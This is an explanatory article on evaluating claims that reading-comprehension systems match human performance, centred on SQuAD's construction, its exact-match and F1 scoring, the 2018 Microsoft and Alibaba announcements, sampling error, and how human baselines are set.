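# How to judge claims of human-level performance on reading-comprehension benchmarks

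## What a reading-comprehension benchmark measures and how it is scored

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a fixed set of passages and questions with an answer key, which researchers use to score computer systems that answer questions about text. The format comes from schools, where teachers judge how well pupils read by asking them questions about a passage. Such tests appeal to AI researchers because the marking is objective, as Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) point out in *NewsQA*.

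Many benchmarks come with a human baseline, which is the score people obtained under a stated procedure. A system reaches human parity when its score equals or exceeds that baseline, and several developers have announced since 2018 that their systems have done so. The significance of such a claim depends on details such as who wrote the questions, where the passages came from and how answers are scored. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, is a good example to study because researchers have measured its human score in more than one way and created new versions of its test from new passages.

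### A passage, a question and a span

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the format with a passage that defines precipitation as a product of condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity", lists its main forms, and describes how droplets merge. The answer key gives "gravity" for the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" and "within a cloud" for a question about where droplets collide with ice crystals.

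Both answers are spans, meaning unbroken stretches of text copied from the passage. Every answer in the original SQuAD is a span, so a system only has to pick a first word and a last word, not compose an answer. A passage of 100 words contains 5,050 possible spans, and the system gets no shortlist. To answer "gravity", a reader would find the right clause and then recognise that "under" introduces a cause there, not a place. Rajpurkar (2017), in *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, likens the task to the last step of a search engine's work, extracting the answer after finding the right document.

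SQuAD mostly tests whether a reader can find a fact that is reworded in the question. Trischler and colleagues sorted 1,000 SQuAD questions by the hardest step each required. In 39.8% of them, the important words of the question also appeared next to the answer, so a keyword search could do well. Another 34.3% required the reader to recognise a paraphrase of a single sentence. Only 20.5% required inference or combining several sentences, and the rest were ambiguous or had no clear answer. Trischler and colleagues were introducing a rival benchmark and had a reason to find SQuAD easy, but Rajpurkar and colleagues' own hand-labelled sample of 192 questions supports their finding, since only 13.6% needed more than one sentence.

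### How Stanford built SQuAD

Rajpurkar and colleagues started from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles that ranked highest on PageRank, a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page, and drew 536 of them at random. They cut the articles into paragraphs, stripped out images and tables, and threw away paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215. (The length rule came in only midway through the work, according to Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, so some shorter paragraphs survive.)

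Crowdworkers, people who take on small paid tasks online, wrote the questions. They lived in the United States or Canada, earned $9 an hour, and had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the shortest stretch of text that answered each. The instructions encouraged workers to ask hard questions in their own words, and the web page disabled copying from the paragraph. But workers could see the paragraph as they wrote, which ties their questions closely to its content. Trischler and colleagues avoided this in NewsQA, a benchmark on CNN news stories. Their question writers saw only a headline and summary points, and a separate group looked for the answers in the full article.

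Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two more answers to each evaluation question, from workers who saw the paragraph and the question but not the first worker's answer. The answers in the key are called reference answers. To get SQuAD's human baseline, the researchers took one worker's answer to each question and scored it against the others.

Finally, the articles were split at random into a training set (80%), a development set (10%) and a test set (10%). *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) gives the counts below for version 1.1, the version used for most of the early claims.

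| Set | Articles | Questions | Reference answers per question | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 442 | 87,599 | 1 | Yes |
| Development | 48 | 10,570 | at least 3 | Yes |
| Test | 46 | 9,533 | at least 3 | No |

Splitting by article rather than by question prevents a system from training on a paragraph and then being tested on the same paragraph with a different question. Stanford's list of development articles includes "Oxygen", "Genghis Khan" and "Doctor Who", and none of the paragraphs from those articles appears in the training set.

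Only the articles differ between the training and test sets. Both sets draw on popular Wikipedia articles, and their questions come from the same pool of workers, who followed the same instructions and had the same few minutes to work. A system can learn the workers' habits from the 87,599 training examples, such as how long an answer usually is or what sort of phrase answers a "when" question, and use them again on the test. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can handle unfamiliar articles of a kind it has trained on extensively, but much weaker evidence that it can handle contracts or novels.

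### Exact match and F1

SQuAD has two scores. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. The scoring program (*Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*, hosted by the AI company Hugging Face) converts the given answer and the reference answer to lower case and deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" before comparing them.

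Suppose there are *N* questions. The system's response to question *j* is *r<sub>j</sub>*, and the reference answers to that question are *a<sub>j</sub>*<sup>1</sup>, *a<sub>j</sub>*<sup>2</sup> and so on. With slight changes of notation, the definitions in Miller and colleagues are:

$$\mathrm{EM} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i \mathbf{1}\{r_j = a_j^i\} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{F1} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i v(r_j, a_j^i)$$

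The term in braces counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. The overlap *v* combines precision *P*, the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference answer, with recall *R*, the share of the reference answer's words that also occur in the response:

$$v = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Both EM and F1 can penalize an acceptable answer. If a system responds "1996" and the reference answer is "in 1996", EM is 0 because the strings differ. Deleting articles does not help, because "in" is a preposition. For F1, the response's single word appears in the reference answer, so precision is 1. One of the reference answer's two words appears in the response, so recall is ½. F1 is therefore 2 × 1 × ½ ÷ 1½, or about 0.67.

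Both formulas reduce this penalty by taking the maximum over the reference answers. If a second worker had highlighted just "1996", the program would keep the better comparison and give full marks on both measures. An extra reference answer can therefore raise a score but never lower it, so two scores are comparable only if both used the same number of reference answers.

F1 counts matching words without regard to their meaning, so "guilty" scored against "not guilty" also earns 0.67. The clean-up deletes punctuation, which turns "3.5 million" into "35 million", so the program would accept one for the other. This will seldom matter when the answer has to come from the passage.

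The scoring program more often makes the opposite error and rejects a good answer. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, read 150 answers that exact match had marked wrong on Natural Questions, a benchmark of web search queries. Twenty differed from the answer key only in phrasing, another 20 were correct but missing from the key, and 17 belonged to questions that nobody could answer without more context. Their model composed its answers freely, which makes mismatches more likely than in SQuAD. But *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) reports the same tendency on four benchmarks with short answers, where three language models used as judges all gave higher scores than EM or F1 did. Some of the points missing from a SQuAD score reflect disagreements about where an answer begins and ends.

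### Training, testing and the distance between them

Developers fit a system to the training set. They use the development set to compare versions and choose settings, so scores on it are somewhat inflated, and they keep the test set for the final score. Stanford does not release SQuAD's test set, so teams upload their programs and Stanford runs them. Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017), in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*, add that this arrangement lets researchers rerun old systems on new tests. The secrecy has proved useful. Miller and colleagues identified three submitted systems whose developers had trained them directly on the public development set, and whose development scores were out of line with their test scores.

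Fine-tuning means training a model on a benchmark's own training questions. The model produces an answer, and the training procedure compares it with the key and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers). This repeats over many thousands of examples. The systems in the early SQuAD contests were all trained this way.

Pretraining comes before that and uses large collections of text without an answer key. In one common method, developers blank out parts of sentences and train the model to restore them. Roberts and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882, with some words removed. After fine-tuning, a model that has learned to fill such gaps can answer a question about when Roosevelt was born. Pretraining complicates the idea of an unseen test because the pretraining text may include test material. Train-test overlap is the presence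 of test items, or parts of them, in the training data, word for word or in paraphrase. Researchers call the overlap contamination when it arises because test material got into the pretraining text. SQuAD's passages are Wikipedia paragraphs, so a model pretrained on Wikipedia may well have been trained on them, even though Stanford put different articles in the training and test sets.

A same-distribution test is one whose items come from the same process as the training items. Statisticians call that process a distribution, and the training and test sets are two samples from it. SQuAD's own test is a same-distribution test. Miller and colleagues built another, matching the original process as closely as they could. They drew 48 new articles from the same list of 10,000, used the text as it stood around June 2016, and gave crowdworkers the original instructions and the original pay, adjusted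 for inflation.

Distribution shift is a change in the source or kind of items between training and testing. Miller and colleagues created one deliberately by applying the same procedure to New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. One of their questions is "How many kids did Robert F. Kennedy have?" A SQuAD system was trained on many similar questions, but here the answer, 11, appears in someone's first-person memories of the neighbourhood rather than in an encyclopedia entry. Because only the source text changed, a fall in the score can be attributed to the text. When the question writers and instructions also change, nobody can tell which change caused the fall.

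### Other formats

The original SQuAD guarantees that each question has an answer in the passage, so a system can do well by choosing the likeliest-looking span without checking that it answers the question. To prevent this, Rajpurkar and colleagues released SQuAD 2.0 in 2018, adding 53,775 questions that crowdworkers wrote to look answerable but that the paragraph cannot answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and, shortly after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act, and the question asks for the treaty's name. The right response is to abstain, which earns full marks on both EM and F1, and any other response earns nothing. A program that always abstains gets 48.9 F1 on the test set, a far higher baseline than on version 1.1, so scores on the two versions should not be compared directly.

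Multiple-choice tests ask the reader to choose among given answers rather than pick out a span of the passage. Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *RACE*, collected 97,687 questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Each question has four options in the examiner's own words. The score is accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly, so random guessing gets about 25%. In one story, a girl hands a letter back to the mailman, saying she cannot afford the postage. The option "She had no money" is wrong because signs on the envelope had already told her the news, which the reader learns only near the end. Crowdworkers who labelled a sample of 500 RACE questions judged that 59.2% required reasoning, nearly three times the share that Trischler and colleagues found in SQuAD.

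Researchers can also ask the questions without giving the model the passage. Roberts and colleagues compare this to a closed-book exam, where a model has only what it retained from training. This format tests knowledge rather than reading, but models do well enough at it to cast doubt on reading scores too. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a Llama model with three billion parameters, small by current standards, answered 39.7% of SQuAD questions correctly without seeing any passage. A counterpart trained on anonymised text, to keep it from memorising facts, answered 1.9% correctly. When an ordinary model answers a SQuAD question correctly with the passage, we therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether it needed the passage.

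## What the SQuAD announcements of January 2018 compared

In mid-January 2018, Microsoft and the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba announced that their systems had reached or passed the human level on SQuAD. Microsoft said its system could answer questions about a document "as well as a human". Alibaba's computing arm, Alibaba Cloud, quoted Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for natural language processing, on "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension".

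Microsoft reported an exact-match (EM) score of 82.650 and Alibaba reported 82.440, both less than 0.35 points above the human baseline of 82.304. Before judging the announcements, it helps to specify which systems and people they compared, on which questions and by which measure.

### The scores

Stanford University publishes a leaderboard for SQuAD, with the human baseline in the top row and the submitted systems ranked below it. These entries for version 1.1 bear on the announcements:

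| Entry | Date | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | | 82.304 | 91.221 |
| Microsoft, r-net+ (ensemble) | 3 January 2018 | 82.650 | 88.493 |
| Alibaba, SLQA+ (ensemble) | 5 January 2018 | 82.440 | 88.607 |
| Microsoft, r-net+ (single model) | 3 January 2018 | 79.901 | 86.536 |
| Alibaba, SLQA+ (single model) | 13 January 2018 | 80.436 | 87.021 |
| Microsoft, nlnet (ensemble) | 9 September 2018 | 85.356 | 91.202 |
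| Microsoft, nlnet (ensemble) | 26 September 2018 | 85.954 | 91.677 |

An ensemble combines the answers of several separately trained models. Both companies needed one to pass the human EM, since their single models fell about two points short. The human baseline used only one crowdworker's answer to each question.

The companies compared only EM. On F1, the crowdworkers were still ahead by more than two and a half points. The two measures disagree because the crowdworkers' inexact answers tended to overlap more with a reference answer than the systems' did. We can work this out from the table. An exact match always gets an F1 of 1, so the difference between F1 and EM is the partial credit for missed questions. The crowdworkers missed 17.696% of the questions and got 8.917 points of partial credit on them, an average of 0.50 per miss. Microsoft's ensemble averaged 0.34 and Alibaba's 0.35.

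This fits what Rajpurkar and colleagues noticed when they first compared people's answers. Most mismatches came from optional words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (O'Brien, 2018), an Associated Press report, describes a more serious error by Microsoft's system. Asked which player on the Carolina Panthers, an American football team, made the most interceptions in the 2015 season, the system chose Josh Norman, although the passage credited him with four and Kurt Coleman with seven. EM gives zero for both kinds of mismatch, while F1 gives zero for the wrong player but 0.67 for the monsoon answer.

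No system passed the human F1 score until September 2018. Microsoft's nlnet fell 0.019 points short on 9 September and passed it on 26 September. On 5 October, Google entered BERT, a pretrained language model, which beat the human baseline on both measures even as a single model. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, the human baseline is 86.831 EM and 89.452 F1. An ensemble from a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company iFLYTEK passed both on 20 March 2019, with 87.147 EM and 89.474 F1.

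The choice of measure therefore changes the date of human parity on SQuAD 1.1 by more than eight months. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) tracks F1 and shows systems passing the human score in September 2018, 25 months after its first data point. For SQuAD 2.0, it puts the same interval at 10 months.

### How large the lead was

EM marks each question as a match or not, so the percentages can be converted to numbers of questions. Of the 9,533 questions, Microsoft's system matched a reference answer on 7,879, Alibaba's on 7,859 and the crowdworkers on 7,846. Microsoft's lead over the human baseline was 33 questions, and Alibaba's was 13.

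A different set of test questions would have produced slightly different scores. The standard error estimates how much a score typically varies for this reason. If a system answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly, and the questions are independent of each other, the standard error in percentage points is:

$$\mathrm{SE} = 100\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 100\sqrt{\frac{0.8265 \times 0.1735}{9533}} \approx 0.39$$

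Microsoft's lead of 0.346 points and Alibaba's of 0.136 were both smaller than the standard error of a single score. The human score has a standard error of about the same size. If the errors in the human and model scores were unrelated, the standard error of the gap between the scores would be about 0.55 points.

Even this is too optimistic, because the questions are not independent. They come from only 46 articles, or about 207 questions per article, and a system that struggles with one article will tend to miss several questions on it. Survey statisticians adjust for such clusters by multiplying the standard error by

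$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where *m* is the number of questions per article and *ρ* is the correlation between results on questions from the same article. A correlation of just 0.01 would raise the standard error from 0.39 to about 0.68 points. That value of *ρ* is only an illustration. Outsiders cannot measure the real one on the hidden test set, though they could estimate it from the public development set.

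The secret test set is a bigger obstacle for F1, because the spread of F1 scores depends on how much partial credit each question earned, which cannot be worked out from the average. So Miller and colleagues gave confidence intervals (ranges that allow for sampling error) for their own new test sets but could not give any for Stanford's original.

The narrow margin was a problem only for the first announcements. In October 2018, Google's BERT ensemble scored 87.433 EM, 489 questions above the human baseline. Sampling error of the size calculated here could not explain that lead.

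### Comparing answers question by question

The system and the crowdworkers answered the same questions, but the calculation above treats their scores as if they came from separate tests. A paired comparison accounts for this by using only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong.

Let *b* be the number of questions that only the system answered correctly, and *c* the number that only the crowdworker did. The lead is *b* − *c*, which was 33 for Microsoft. When the lead is small, its standard error is roughly the square root of *b* + *c*. The more often the system and the crowdworker are both right or both wrong, the smaller *b* + *c* is and the more precisely we can measure the lead. Some questions are so ambiguous that anyone could get them wrong, so the two sets of errors probably overlap.

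A common rule of thumb is that a lead should be at least about two standard errors. Microsoft's lead of 33 questions would have met that standard only if *b* + *c*, the number of questions on which only one side succeeded, was no more than about 270. The system missed 1,654 questions and the crowdworkers missed 1,687, so more than 90% of each side's misses would have had to be on the same questions. That seems unlikely given how different their errors were. For Alibaba's lead of 13, *b* + *c* could have been no more than about 42.

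To settle the matter, an analyst would need a record of whether the system and the crowdworker each matched a reference answer on every test question. The record would also have to identify each question's article, so that the analyst could check whether a few articles produced most of the lead. The leaderboard gives only totals. Researchers could run the same analysis on the public development set, but the systems would have an advantage there because developers tune them on it.

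### Three kinds of claim

Microsoft's ensemble, trained on SQuAD, matched a reference answer on 7,879 of 9,533 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Crowdworkers, answering once per question, matched another worker's answer on 7,846. The claim that the system scored at least as well as the baseline on these items under this scoring is a test-set claim. Supporting it requires only the two scores and a description of how they were obtained. Sampling error is irrelevant because the claim covers only these questions. Microsoft and Alibaba both had good evidence for a test-set claim on EM, but the same leaderboard shows that the claim was false on F1.

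A broader claim, about the population, is that the system would do as well as people on new items made in the same way, which here means new questions by similar crowdworkers about other popular Wikipedia articles. Sampling error matters for this claim, including the variation between articles. The choice of people also matters, since other crowdworkers might have scored higher or lower, as does whether developers had adapted their systems to the test. Miller and colleagues distinguish a system's error on a test set from its error on the whole population of similar questions. They call the difference the adaptivity gap when it arises because teams used earlier test results to choose their next system. SQuAD teams could see their official scores and submit again. An earlier Microsoft ensemble, entered on 17 December 2017, scored 82.136, just short of the human EM.

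In January 2018 the evidence for a population claim was inconclusive. Given the scores, the systems could have been slightly better or slightly worse than the crowdworkers at producing exact matches. To claim rough equality, the companies would have had to say how small a difference counts as equal and show that the true gap was smaller.

An ability claim says that a system reads text in general as well as people do. Supporting it requires evidence from many kinds of text and question, a comparison with people who are trying their best, and some assurance that the system gets its answers from the passage. One test on Wikipedia paragraphs cannot provide all of this, however far the system outscores people.

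In their most prominent wording, the companies made claims about their systems' reading ability. Microsoft's headline referred to "a document" and "a human" without limiting either, and Si spoke of reading comprehension as a whole. In the text below its headline, Microsoft described the same comparison more carefully. It named the benchmark and the measure, and described Alibaba's score as "also about the same as a human". It also quoted Ming Zhou, assistant managing director of Microsoft Research Asia, who said that people were still much better than machines at understanding the complexity and nuance of language.

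### The objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI claims, warned on Twitter on 15 January of "grossly misleading reports", in posts that The Next Web reprinted. He argued that SQuAD shows machines can highlight relevant passages, not that they understand them. This is a sound objection to the ability claim, but the test's format alone doesn't justify it. People also answer SQuAD questions by highlighting text, and nobody concludes that they failed to understand it. The objection holds because we have plenty of other evidence that people understand what they read, whereas for these systems the test score was most of the evidence.

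Percy Liang, one of SQuAD's creators, gave a more specific reason for doubt, which is that a system asked when somebody was born can use the word "when" as a cue to look for dates in the passage. This kind of shortcut fails on the interceptions question, because both players' names are the right type of answer and appear near the right words, so a reader has to compare seven with four. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) quotes Liang's remark that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder". School tests often ask why a character did something or what would have happened otherwise, and the passage may not contain a phrase that can be copied as the answer.

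Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued that much of comprehension depends on what a person learned before reading the passage, and that the two systems lacked this kind of context (reported in Feldman 2018, *AI Software Outperforms Humans on Reading Comprehension Test*). This was a fair description of the gap in 2018. Pretraining has since given language models a great deal of background knowledge, so the objection does not apply to current systems in the same form.

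Yoav Goldberg, who specializes in language processing at Bar-Ilan University, objected to how the comparison measured human performance. Full Fact quotes him as saying that SQuAD was a benchmark for machine-learning methods and that the human evaluation served "to assess the quality of the dataset, not the humans’ abilities". Full Fact adds that the crowdworkers earned about six cents per answer and had about 24 seconds for each.

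Goldberg is right that a quality check makes a poor measure of how well people can read. But the comparison predates the companies' announcements. In 2016, Rajpurkar and colleagues called the figure "human performance" and presented the gap between it and their own system's score as room for improvement. Stanford then put the figure at the top of the leaderboard. When researchers use a human score to show how much systems need to improve, it is natural for developers to announce that their systems have reached it.

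Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told O'Brien that systems cannot surpass people on such a test, because people define what counts as correct. In one of Full Fact's examples, one person gave "Edinburgh" as the home of the Scottish Parliament while two others chose "Scottish Parliament building". Both answers are reasonable, but the person who wrote "Edinburgh" lost the mark. A system that learns which phrasing crowdworkers usually prefer can beat that person on EM without reading any better. Littman still thought it impressive that the systems had matched the human score.

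### The case for a milestone

The strongest evidence for calling the result a milestone is the speed of progress. In August 2016 a system from Singapore Management University scored 60.474 EM on the leaderboard. Less than a year and a half later, the best system scored 22 points higher. Pranav Rajpurkar, SQuAD's lead author, observed that before SQuAD nobody could have said with confidence that computers would match people even on factual questions about Wikipedia. This argument supports calling the result progress on a defined task. It depends only on the test-set claim, or at most the population claim, and would be almost as strong if the system had fallen a few questions short of the human score.

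The companies also argued that the technology was useful. Microsoft was already using earlier versions of its SQuAD models in its Bing search engine, and Alibaba had used the underlying technology to answer customers' questions during its annual shopping festival. Systems can be useful for such work without matching people, since they can answer many questions instantly.

Microsoft's more ambitious examples included drivers consulting a car manual, and doctors and lawyers searching long documents for medical findings or legal precedents. Durusau (2018), in *For Some Definition of “Read” and “Answer”*, objected that picking a phrase out of a given paragraph falls far short of this. A lawyer's system must first find the right paragraph among thousands, then perhaps combine it with others. SQuAD tests neither step and contains no car manuals or court judgments. Microsoft's chief technology officer,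 Kevin Scott, praised the result but wrote that computers were still "a long way" from comprehending general text as people do.

### How the claim changed in retelling

Journalists often repeated the headlines without the qualifications. Microsoft had said its model did "as well as" people, but Hernandez (2018) reported that it did better, in *Microsoft AI Model Surpasses Humans in Reading Comprehension*. Bloomberg's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) compared the AI with the reader, although the human score came from crowdworkers.

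Bloomberg also reported that Alibaba's system had answered more than 100,000 questions. The whole dataset is roughly that size, but most of it is training material and less than a tenth is the test set. The mistake makes the result look much more certain than it was. With 100,000 test questions, the standard error of a score would be about 0.12 points instead of 0.39, and Microsoft's lead would be nearly three times the standard error. Lee (2018) repeated the figure in *The Mercury News* and described a contest between "human and robot", although the crowdworkers had supplied their answers about two years earlier and were not competing with anyone.

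Accounts differed over who came first. The leaderboard dates Microsoft's entry two days before Alibaba's. Alibaba dated its score to 11 January and, according to Bloomberg, said that Microsoft's result became final a day later. Perhaps the leaderboard shows submission dates, while Alibaba used the dates the scores came back.

Sceptical coverage contained errors too. The Next Web argued that the systems were closer to recalling facts than to reading, because they could search the whole of Wikipedia. But SQuAD gives the system the paragraph along with the question, as it did the crowdworkers, so the system did not have to search for it.

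Microsoft later narrowed the claim. Its post *Machine Reading Systems Are Becoming More Conversational* describes the SQuAD result as human parity on "single-round question answering" and calls general reading comprehension an unsolved problem. The same post announces a new result on CoQA, a Stanford benchmark of linked questions in a conversation, where an ensemble submitted in March 2019 scored 89.4 F1 against 88.8 for people. This time Microsoft also gave separate scores for Reddit posts and science texts, which were not in the training set. Its system scored 88.0 on these, against 87.4 for people.

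## How the human score is set

Researchers who set a human baseline must choose who answers the questions, how much practice, time and pay those people get, how to combine their answers, and what to compare the answers with. Each choice can move the score by several points. Published human scores on SQuAD run from 80.7 to 95.1 F1, a range more than five times the 2.7 points by which Microsoft's ensemble trailed the human F1 in January 2018.

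### SQuAD's human scores

| People | Questions | Source | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crowdworker per question | Test, version 1.0 | Rajpurkar and colleagues | 77.0 | 86.8 |
| One crowdworker per question | Development, version 1.0 | Rajpurkar and colleagues | 80.3 | 90.5 |
| One crowdworker per question | Test, version 1.1 | Stanford University | 82.304 | 91.221 |
| Four English speakers | 1,000 from the development set | Trischler and colleagues | 65.0 | 80.7 |
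| Researchers who had practised | About 1,000 from the development set | Miller and colleagues | – | 95.1 |

Stanford obtained all three crowdworker scores the same way, using the second answer to each question as the human response. Yet the test score rose by 5.3 points EM and 4.4 points F1 between the 2016 paper and an article Rajpurkar published in April 2017. Rajpurkar described the method again and gave the higher figures without mentioning the lower ones. The leaderboard credits its human score to the 2016 paper, which contains different numbers. Stanford seems never to have published a reason for the change.

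The 2016 results are for version 1.0 of the dataset, while the leaderboard uses version 1.1. On version 1.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues' own system scored 51.0 F1 on both the development and test sets, so the two sets seem to have been about equally hard, but the crowdworkers scored 3.7 points lower on the test set. That difference is gone in version 1.1. *FQuAD* (d'Hoffschmidt, Belblidia and colleagues, 2020), which presents a French counterpart to SQuAD, lists human scores of 80.5 EM and 91 F1 for the version 1.1 development set. These are almost the same as in 2016, so nearly all the change was in the test set.

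Extra reference answers could have raised the human test score, but they would have helped systems too, and Rajpurkar and colleagues mention one system that scored about the same on both versions. An error in the human answers for the original test set, corrected in version 1.1, would fit the pattern better, but this is only a guess. A developer who quoted the 2016 paper in January 2018 would have had a much lower human score to beat than one who quoted the leaderboard.

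Trischler and colleagues had measured four people on their own benchmark, NewsQA. For a fair comparison with SQuAD, they gave the same four people 1,000 SQuAD questions. The four scored 80.7 F1, which is 9.8 points below Stanford's human score for the development set.

Part of that difference probably comes from a somewhat harder sample or stricter scoring. Trischler and colleagues' own system scored 70.9 F1 on the whole development set but 68.5 on these 1,000 questions. If the human score dropped by the same 2.4 points, that would explain about a quarter of the difference. The rest may be because the readers were unfamiliar with SQuAD's answer style, although Trischler and colleagues do not describe what instructions or practice the readers had.

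### When systems reached each score

The choice of human score changes the date of parity by more than two years. The dates in the first three rows of the table below are the latest possible, because an earlier system may already have passed the same score.

| Human score to beat | A system that beat it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 80.7 F1, four English speakers | DocumentQA, 81.0 | 2017 |
| 77.0 EM, crowdworkers in the 2016 paper | Microsoft ensemble, 82.136 | 17 December 2017 |
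| 86.8 F1, crowdworkers in the 2016 paper | Microsoft r-net+ ensemble, 88.493 | 3 January 2018 |
| 82.304 EM, crowdworkers on the leaderboard | Microsoft r-net+ ensemble, 82.650 | 3 January 2018 |
| 91.221 F1, crowdworkers on the leaderboard | Microsoft nlnet ensemble, 91.677 | 26 September 2018 |
| 95.1 F1, practised researchers | LUKE, 95.379 | 10 April 2020 |

These comparisons are rough where the people answered development questions, because the systems' scores are for the hidden test set. The last row is also very close. XLNet, a model from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, had already scored 95.080 in May 2019, which rounds to the researchers' 95.1.

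The researchers answered only about 1,000 questions, so their score is less precise than the systems'. Their average does not fix the standard error, but it does set an upper limit. Each question contributes between 0 and 1, and for a given average the spread is greatest when every question scores exactly 0 or 1. For an average of 0.951, the limit in percentage points is:

$$\mathrm{SE} \le 100\sqrt{\frac{0.951 \times 0.049}{1000}} \approx 0.68$$

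This assumes that the questions are independent. LUKE's lead of about 0.3 points could easily be chance. Even the highest score on the leaderboard, 95.719 by LG AI Research's ANNA in July 2021, is only 0.6 points above the researchers' score, but 4.5 points above the official human baseline.

### Who answers, and with how much practice

Stanford hired crowdworkers who had completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks and had a 97% approval rate. Such workers are a reasonable choice because they are numerous, cheap enough to cover every question, and closer to the general public than a university department is. The approval rate screens out some careless workers but does not measure reading ability.

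Miller and colleagues doubted that crowdworkers make a strong baseline. The workers did not know the usual style of SQuAD answers, such as how much detail to include, and nobody told them how they were doing. So the paper's graduate-student and postdoctoral authors answered questions themselves. Each first worked through 500 questions from the training set and compared the answers with the key. They then used the same web page and procedure as the crowdworkers. (On text from other sources, their average score fell by no more than 3.0 points.)

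If both people and systems practise on a benchmark, it is easier to attribute the remaining difference in their scores to reading. If only the system has practised, its lead may show only that it has learned where SQuAD answers usually begin and end. One objection is that practice teaches people the benchmark's patterns, so their scores no longer reflect ordinary reading, but systems learn those patterns too, from 175 times as many questions.

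The researchers were not typical readers, however. They were highly educated, had a professional interest in the task, and were conducting a study that compared people with machines. Their score of 95.1 is good evidence of what careful, skilled readers can achieve on SQuAD, but it would be a poor estimate of the average adult's score.

Other fields have been clearer about whom a machine has to beat. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, a critique of baselines in natural-language understanding, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) cite IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which played Garry Kasparov, and its quiz system Watson, which played two *Jeopardy!* champions. They complain that language researchers often estimate the human baseline vaguely and then treat it as an accepted standard. "Human performance" could mean the average person, a practised person or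 the best person available, and a system could beat one of these and lose to another.

### Time and pay

For SQuAD 2.0, Stanford raised the suggested time per answer from 24 seconds to one minute and the pay from $9 to $10.50 an hour. d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues recruited students through a student-run company at CentraleSupélec, a French engineering school, and asked for an average of 30 seconds per answer.

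Cost is the main argument for a fast pace. The SQuAD 1.1 development and test sets contain 20,103 questions. At the suggested speed, collecting two additional answers to each would take about 268 hours and cost about $2,400 in wages. The same sets in SQuAD 2.0 have a similar number of questions, but Stanford collected an average of 4.8 answers to each at the slower pace, which comes to about 1,660 hours and $17,400. Few research groups could afford to pay a specialist to spend several minutes on every question.

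People who expect to finish a question in 24 seconds have little reason to reread a paragraph or reconsider where an answer should end, even though the pace is only a suggestion and Stanford says it paid for the hours that an article required. Nobody can tell from SQuAD how much hurrying lowered the human score, because Stanford changed the pace, the pay, the questions and the method of combining answers all at once between versions 1.1 and 2.0.

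The time allowed matters far more with long documents. *LongBench v2*, which Bai, Tu and colleagues released in December 2024, has 503 multiple-choice questions about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. Human experts had 15 minutes per question and answered 53.7% correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 57.7%, and the best model that answered directly scored 50.1%.

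At 250 words a minute, a person can read 3,750 words in 15 minutes, less than half of the shortest text. The experts could search the documents but not read them in full. Their score therefore measures how well people can quickly find an answer in a document they have not had time to read. This is a realistic test of some office work, and it supports the claim that o1-preview did slightly better than experts under that time limit. It does not support the claim that the model understood the documents better than a person who had read them. More capable models have appeared since, but a larger lead over the same 53.7% would not show this either. To test that claim, researchers would need to know how the experts' accuracy rises when they have an hour or a day.

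### One answer, an average or a vote

A baseline built from single answers, like SQuAD 1.1's, has the advantage of showing how an individual performs, including lapses of attention and odd wording. But the choice of the second answer as the human response is arbitrary, and a different worker might have scored higher or lower.

For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues hired new crowdworkers and chose the most common answer to each question. They broke ties by preferring an answer to an abstention and a shorter answer to a longer one. Preferring shorter answers probably raised the score, because the instructions for SQuAD 1.1 had asked for the shortest span that answers the question. The human score on the development set was 86.3 EM and 89.0 F1, about half a point below the leaderboard's human figures for the test set. They add that the SQuAD 1.1 figure, which is based on a single person, probably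 underestimates human accuracy.

A vote can make a large difference. Suppose that five people must decide whether a question has an answer in the paragraph, and that each is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are right is:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.85)^k(0.15)^{5-k} \approx 0.973$$

A human score based on majority vote can be higher than any individual's score. If five people each answer 85% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. Voting removes careless slips, but the gain is smaller in practice because a confusing question will mislead several people at once.

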